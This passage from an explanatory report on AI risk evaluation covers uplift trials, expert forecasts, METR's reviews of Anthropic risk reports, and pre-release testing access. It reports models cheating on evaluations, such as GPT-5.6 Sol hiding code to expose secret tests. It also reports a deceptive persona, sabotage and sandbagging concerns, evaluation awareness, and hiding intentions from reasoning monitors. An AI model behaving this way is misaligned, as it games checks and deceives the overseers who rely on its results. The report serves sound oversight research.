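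Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are there. METR therefore suggests that companies pool their money or that government institutes run such trials, perhaps twice a year. Developers would still run quick tests on every model, and use the trials to check whether those tests measure real risks. This works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't take it back when a trial finds a danger six months later.

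Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Its work includes preventing AI from helping someone build a biological weapon, as well as medical research. The lab could be a suitable place for long trials, if its managers choose to fund them.

### Whether experts overrate the dangers in their own field

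Critics object that specialists overrate risks in their own field. People who spend their careers on dangerous viruses may think about the worst cases more than others do, and may forget how hard the work is for a beginner. If so, a developer that relies on them will set its thresholds too low and restrict useful models unnecessarily.

Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, what share of participants would complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the virologists were the least accurate. Their median forecast was 30% for the internet group and 40% for the group with AI models, while the superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The biosecurity experts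 came in between. The samples were small and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, though the ranking stayed the same in most of the researchers' checks.

The figures support only part of the objection. The virologists' median estimates imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' larger error was expecting novices to do well even without AI. Small errors at each step can compound into a mistake of this size. Someone who rates the chance of success two-thirds too high at each of three steps will rate the whole sequence about 4.6 times too high. Virologists are therefore doubtful judges of how often beginners fail, but still good judges of which steps the work requires and whether someone has done them correctly.

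Specialists were not the only ones to make this error. All three groups expected AI to help more than it did, and so did the researchers when they planned the trial. The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a very large outbreak caused by people, by accident or on purpose, in 2028. The median was only slightly lower, at 0.18%, among those who had forecast the trial most accurately. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

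Parry and colleagues also asked how a future result would change these estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, the median estimate for an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could set a score of concern in the same way, by asking its own experts this kind of question before a test and deciding which answer would require stronger safeguards.

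Trials with real participants are thus a good check on expert judgement, within limits. The 2025 trial tested novices on established laboratory methods. Testing whether AI helps a skilled team design something new would be much harder, because such people are difficult to recruit and there is no standard way to mark original work. Participants may also use a model badly. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker with more time might learn to get better help. For threats that can't be simulated safely or quickly, developers still have to rely on expert judgement, which they can improve by asking people from several fields and recording how their forecasts turn out.

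### When the knowledge is classified

Such checks are harder when the experts can't reveal what they know. Much biological testing avoids this problem, but a developer's staff may be unable to tell whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous or merely sounds technical.

Anthropic went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to have its Claude models tested. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, a month after a presidential memorandum called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information from the models in a secure environment. The two organisations then began developing a safeguard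 together.

The agency supplied a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts such conversations into harmless and concerning ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that they tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, to avoid exposing real users' conversations. The agency checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly, and its accuracy was 96%.

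With this arrangement, Anthropic could use the agency's judgement without receiving all the knowledge behind it, but people without a security clearance can't check whether the list of signs is complete. The accuracy figure also depends on how closely the invented prompts resemble real attempts. Anthropic has since put the classifier into use and, by its own assessment, early data suggest it works well on real conversations. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could make similar arrangements with the agency.

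Such work depends on good relations with a government, and Anthropic's have been uneven. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to make its technology available for "any lawful use". Even so, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reported that the White House had approved continued supply to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Partnerships* page announced a wider agreement to supply Claude to government offices and $150 million over three years for a federal science programme called the Genesis Mission. These agreements show that the company still works with the government, but not whether the nuclear testing has continued. A developer that relies on one agency for knowledge it can't get elsewhere needs a plan in case that agency withdraws.

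### Harms that depend on the social setting

Some harms arise from how ordinary people use a model, without any attacker or secret information, and the people who understand these harms best may be neither engineers nor scientists. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposes evaluating such harms at three levels. For misinformation, a test of the model alone can measure how often it makes false statements. A study of people using the model can show whether they believe those statements, which may depend on who they are and how clearly the product labels its output. A study of society can examine whether trust in shared sources of information is falling, which depends partly on whether there are institutions that check facts and correct errors.

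An example from Partnership on AI shows why the choice of experts matters. A team that has worked on healthcare, but never on home care, starts to build a chatbot to help home-care aides in emergencies. A doctor could check the medical advice. An aide might point out that someone holding up a client who has fallen can't type, or that the people most likely to use the chatbot are new staff working alone at night. Clients might worry about what the chatbot records. An ambulance service might know which emergencies are already reported too late, and a health regulator might know which procedures aides are allowed to perform. The developer's staff would have to turn these points into tests, such as having aides use the chatbot by voice during a simulated emergency.

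The same five steps can guide this work with some changes. The team traces how an answer from the product leads to an action and then to an injury or a loss, rather than an attacker's route. It looks for what normally protects people, such as a supervisor who answers the phone, rather than what stops an attacker, and asks whether the product might weaken that protection. Public bodies can supply complaint records and accident figures that no developer has.

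Setting the score of concern is harder here because it requires deciding which errors are acceptable and who should bear them. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation is never neutral, since somebody has to choose what to measure and what counts as safe enough. A chatbot that works well on average may still fail people who speak a minority language. Engineers can measure that gap but have no special authority to call it acceptable, so the people affected have a good claim to take part in the decision. But a few invited users can't speak for everyone, and they may disagree with each other or with a regulator. A developer can learn from early consultation what to watch for in harms that build up slowly across society, but will have to collect much of the evidence after release.

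## In-house risk assessment and its review by outsiders

Once experts and staff have turned a threat model into tests, the developer's own staff do most of the work of running them on each version of the AI model and interpreting the scores. They can start during training, and if a result surprises them, they can look up how the company trained the model. Outsiders usually arrive later and check the staff's reasoning, using whatever evidence the company lets them see.

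Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a useful case because much of its assessment is public. Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on the tests of a new model) and two risk reports covering the model. METR reviewed all of one risk report and part of the other.

### Tests during training

Staff test checkpoints repeatedly because a fault can appear early in training and be hard to see later. Anthropic noticed a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of Claude Opus 4, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Someone who tested only the finished model might have missed it. METR therefore asked Anthropic what it had done about the persona and what effect this had. It also asked whether any checkpoint had ever "sandbagged", meaning performed badly on purpose.

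The developer can also examine the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a common method in post-training, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. If some tasks reward the model for gaining power over its surroundings, it may learn to seek power elsewhere. Anthropic used an AI model to scan Opus 4.6's training tasks for such incentives. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, as Anthropic told METR privately, so staff did a basic check that those tasks looked no more worrying than the rest. Outsiders without the training tasks could not have done either check.

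Testers also need training records to judge how far they can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They read this reasoning for signs of misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. If the developer has penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. The absence of bad intentions in the reasoning is then weak evidence that the model has none, and testers can learn only from the training records whether the developer applied such penalties.

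To test for dangerous abilities, a developer's staff use versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without the released versions' safeguards as standard in cybersecurity tests. A developer has good reason to limit access to these versions to a few people.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model could deceive the people supervising it. The model has to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic found Opus 4.6 significantly better at this than earlier models and called the result concerning, though not enough to undermine its other conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic privately disclosed flaws in the experiment and thought the model's true performance was probably lower. This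 made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments.

The developer has to make the release decision itself, because it controls the model and the safeguards and is responsible for what it sells. The timing of the reviews also left METR little chance to influence the release of Opus 4.6. METR began its official review of the sabotage report on 11 February and published it on 12 March. By then, customers had been using the model for weeks without major incidents. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without this evidence, which the people who approved the release did not have.

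### Independence inside the company

A testing team that reports to the head of model development relies on someone who wants the model released on time for its budget and promotions. A developer can reduce this pressure by having the team report to a risk officer or the board instead. It can also set up an internal audit, in which employees who did not write the risk assessment check whether it followed the company's rules and whether its argument is sound.

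Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with a signed internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and an outside review by METR. METR saw a draft of the internal review while preparing its own. When METR asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that nobody had reported a breach of company policy related to sabotage risk.

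A better reporting line can't remove the assumptions that colleagues share, or their wish to agree. Anthropic faced this difficulty when judging whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model scored so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three people first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

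METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that following up only on the worrying answers could push the result in one direction. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table was labelled as covering abilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five staff members it questioned further, but METR saw only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic could have reduced the bias by also questioning some of the 11 who had given reassuring answers, since they might have misread the question too.

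Independence does not guarantee influence either. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, a newsletter article by thezvi, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to include their culture as well as rules. This is one former employee's view, but outsiders rely on the reports he worked on.

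### What published reports leave out

Most outsiders never see internal evidence and have to rely on the system card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three such reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets. Under STREAM, a report should state, for example, how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, what the testers did to get the best performance, and how well human experts scored.

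For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then worked with the third to settle any differences between their scores. The analysts sent the results to the companies, which could object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of good practice.

For 16 of the 23 STREAM criteria, at least one of the three reports gave some or all of the required information, but the reporting on any single test was much less complete. The o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19.

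The omissions could change a reader's conclusions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. One of these comparisons was inexact because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

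OpenAI's report on o3 gave a misleading impression of progress in virology. It used a version of SecureBio's test with one correct answer per question, on which both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may have been unable to show the difference. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the report, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might affect the results.

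All three reports lacked sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Claude's report, for instance, included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. A low score is also hard to interpret without a full account of elicitation, because the testers may have used the model badly.

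Developers have reasons to withhold some of these details, which might help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers remove the sensitive parts of a sample question and give the full elicitation method to an independent body, which can confirm publicly that the method was sound. They chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so reporting across the industry was probably worse than they found. They thought that reporting was becoming more detailed, and their comparison is weak evidence about reports published in late 2026.

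### AI agents as extra staff

A large developer now produces more evidence about its models than its employees can read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

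Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read those 9.2 million.

The agents let Anthropic do more work than it could have hired people to do. But the first search missed the incident because it did not cover all the relevant transcripts, and searching the same files faster would not have helped. Anthropic discovered the gap only because it had to give material to an outside body.

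Developers also use one model to judge another, but the two models can share blind spots. The older Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading in some tests of whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by a copy of itself. METR recommends using several different models for important checks and having people verify a sample of their judgements. Outside evaluators also use AI this way. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how METR had AI review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 when evaluating it. The review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

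Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's own assessment of misalignment. A model may well spot a gap in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence when the argument is about whether models like it can be trusted.

It is hard to measure how much agents add to an evaluation team's output. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR's own trials have made it sceptical of self-reported gains from AI. If the gain is real, the teams building the models benefit too, so testers may have more capacity and still fall behind.

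### How outsiders check the developer's work

Outsiders need different material to rerun a test, review its method or review the whole argument. To rerun a test, they need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a rerun can catch mistakes and may also show that a small change in wording alters the score. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so small differences between the two sets of results do not prove that anyone made an error.

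METR was one of the outsiders who reviewed the method of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments. These reviews led OpenAI to change its final training process. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published a summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up in October 2025, so the public record includes a reviewer's account as well as the developer's.

Outsiders review a whole argument by looking for flaws in its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum lists common ones, such as treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety, or using a conclusion to support one of its own premises. METR breaks a risk report into separate claims and asks, for each one, whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. This lets it accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

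Reviewers may also need facts that aren't in any document. METR therefore uses an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions the developer has to confirm or deny. One is that no training has quietly reduced the model's measured abilities. Another is that METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance the developer has seen. METR first used the checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and then with Anthropic in 2025.

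A developer could answer such a list wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. METR asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account did not substantially conflict with the answers. One interview is a very limited check, but the method could work well with more people.

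### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Its access and its freedom to publish varied.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to questions, one interview | Checked for confidential material; changed nothing |
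| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February risk report | Extra document on the evidence, survey questions, internal review | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August risk report | Internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
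| November 2026 | Automated research, August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; METR could say whether this affected its findings |

The 2025 review was a pilot. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4 or 4.1 sabotaging its work in ways that led to catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. METR agreed, but thought Anthropic was too confident that a model would have to write out its reasoning before it could deceive anyone, because a model might learn to hide simple bad intentions with little or no written reasoning.

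Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. METR couldn't verify some information, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

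For Opus 4.6, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises them as tests may behave well only because it is being watched. METR wanted the company to measure how often this happened and how it affected the results.

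METR also had evidence of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6, compared with five by Opus 4.5. The comparison was rough, because METR used different software and different checks for the two models. Cheating on a programming task is also much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but METR took the cheating as a sign that other faults might have gone undetected too.

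Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR still recommended better tests of the upper limit of the model's abilities, and more monitoring of Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Monitoring covered 10% of that use at the time, and METR suggested raising this to nearly 100%.

METR made its strongest criticism, of the staff survey, in May 2026. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. The sample was also small. If 17% of a large workforce believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

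METR also found that one of the five employees whom Anthropic had contacted again never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had wrongly counted this as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct the error, so METR wrote a second version of its review that took account of the change. METR advised readers to use the first version, which judged the report as Anthropic had originally presented it.

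METR and Anthropic also disagreed about what Anthropic needed to prove. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI progress could become dangerously fast well before full automation, for instance if models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science.

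METR did not look closely at research in biology or cybersecurity, where it said it lacked expertise, and it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A developer that wants its whole risk report checked therefore needs several reviewers. SecureBio, which has also reviewed an Anthropic risk report, can cover biological risks.

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's Japanese-language article on Mythos 5 (2026). The company's risk report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model used inside the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review but had not done so when thezvi commented on the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

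METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they worked only from the report. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to a summary in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The review of automated research drew on much more evidence. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using internal data and interviews with staff. This study was separate from the newer arrangement under which METR's staff work inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

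METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This mattered more than the earlier disputes about reasoning, because the thresholds are meant to mark when the company needs stronger evidence or protection. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

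Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

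Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the details from the public, but a weaker one for withholding them from a second independent reviewer bound by the same confidentiality. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

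## External evaluation before release

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied mostly on documents and answers to questions. In a pre-release evaluation, outsiders test the model itself, usually in the last few weeks before customers can use it. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a useful example because METR described what it received, why the measurement went wrong and how much control OpenAI had over the text.

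### Agreeing on the claim

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator need to agree on the claim that the results should support or refute. OpenAI's May 2026 guide, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, sorts most claims into three kinds: that a model has a certain ability, that its safeguards withstand a certain attack, or that it does better or worse than another model. The developer knows which decision it has to make, and the evaluator knows what it can measure in the time available. Settling in advance which result would count against the claim also helps.

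METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Three months later, METR (2026) examined whether using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it did not check whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy and did not assess the model's alignment.

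Readers can easily mistake a narrow claim about external testing for a wider one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the company's conclusion about automated research and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Someone who read only the card's summary might think outsiders had confirmed the model's position under Anthropic's policy, which METR had expressly not tried to do.

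A claim can also rely on an earlier evaluation. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it had already found that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. It therefore had to show only that the new model was a "low-risk incremental improvement", with no important changes to its design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. This saves time, but five releases that each improve on the last by 30% produce a model 3.7 times as capable on the same measure, so the evaluator has to reassess from time to time whether the model is dangerous.

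### Granting access

The developer then decides what the evaluator may use and see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. They may also get versions that don't refuse requests, or permission to switch off the filters. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can examine and change the model's internal states while it runs, and can train it towards any goal they choose.

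Deeper access is useful because asking questions is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's probabilities, the evaluator can estimate how likely such an answer is without waiting for it to appear. Further training can bring out abilities that the model has learned not to show, which gives the evaluator a better idea of what an attacker could get from it.

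Information covers the training data, the way the developer will deploy the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. An evaluator who knows that the developer's own tests gave a higher score can look for a mistake in the setup. Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, which they offer as a common vocabulary for developers, evaluators and regulators:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
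|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, checkpoints, a version that doesn't refuse, chain of thought, filters on or off | Further training on chosen data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Internal states, training towards a custom goal, the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Tool configurations and settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules |
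| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They tie the levels to the European Union's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access. In their view, developers could already offer Level 2, but nobody outside a company had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

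METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Its access to the model was therefore black-box, though broader than a customer's.

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model creates security risks. An evaluator who can see word probabilities might work out the model's size and design, and an evaluator who trains the model on dangerous data creates material that an attacker would want. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection.

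Extra access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to words lets evaluators learn more from fewer attempts, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with three days can make little use of a hundred pages of internal results, and evaluators can't learn from company documentation about a hidden behaviour that nobody at the company knows about.

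### How short tests and weak versions mislead

Most evaluators have had much less than 20 business days of access. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect access times from developers' and evaluators' reports, and spot-checked the results. The table gives some of these times, along with METR's own figure for Opus 5.5. Many developers don't disclose access times, so the examples may not be typical.

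| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
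| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. These evaluators run existing tests because they lack time to design new ones, adapt the software to the model or repeat a failed run. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who can make 300 attempts a day has a 55% chance of missing it in two days and a 5% chance in ten. An evaluator who missed it could truthfully report finding nothing in either case.

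The version of the model tested matters as much as the time. Suppose a model can complete 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the developer considers 30% cause for concern. If the tested version refuses half of the tasks it can complete, it scores 20% and appears safe. An attacker who gets past the refusals has a model that scores 40%. An early checkpoint can also mislead, because later training may add skills it lacks. METR's test of GPT-4.5, for example, used an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released.

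An evaluator with little time to test a model before release can decline to draw a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Readers of a system card learn more from that than from a weak test with a reassuring result, provided the developer explains why there was no assessment, as Anthropic did.

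### Choosing the harness and the budget

An evaluator who has the right version of a model still has to get it to perform well. Modern models work through long tasks using a harness, the software that gives them tools, keeps track of what they have done and lets them retry after a mistake. Whether a model finishes a task may depend on which harness it uses.

OpenAI's guidance is to choose the harness to fit the claim:

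| Claim | Suitable setup | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The model can or can't do a task | The strongest tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The score understates the ability |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The score reflects the software as well as the model |
| The safeguards withstand an attacker | The strongest believable attack within that attacker's means | The result covers only cruder attacks |

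In OpenAI's own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used "compaction", which condenses the record of a long task while keeping the important parts. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

Budget has a similar effect. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test shows only what the model did with that amount of money and time, so it can't establish the most the model could do.

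A low success rate may be worrying if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt at an attack costs $200 and 2% succeed. A success then costs $10,000 on average, which a criminal group could afford if failed attempts didn't harm its plans. OpenAI suggests reporting the average cost per success where evaluators can measure it, because a reader who sees only "2%" may dismiss the danger.

A standard harness is still the right choice for comparing models over time. METR uses one to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models in the new setup so that readers could compare them. But a harness fixed for fairness may not suit a new model, so a time horizon is a better guide to the trend than to the most a particular model can do.

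### Checking whether the score is valid

A high score can also be wrong, because a model may find the answer key, exploit an error in the scoring program or satisfy the wording of a task without doing the work. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Reviewers then read the model's attempts and found that some apparent successes were cheating. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR gave those attempts no credit.

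The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one case the model hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
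|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. A model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 50%, but from only four tasks. METR had this problem with its longest tasks, which are most informative about a very capable model, and for several of them it had no honest attempts left.

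None of the three methods is clearly correct. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the lowest figure may be too low. The highest figure includes credit for work the model didn't do, though finding a hidden flaw in the test is a skill that matters in cybersecurity. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation therefore depended a good deal on evidence from the developer to answer the main question.

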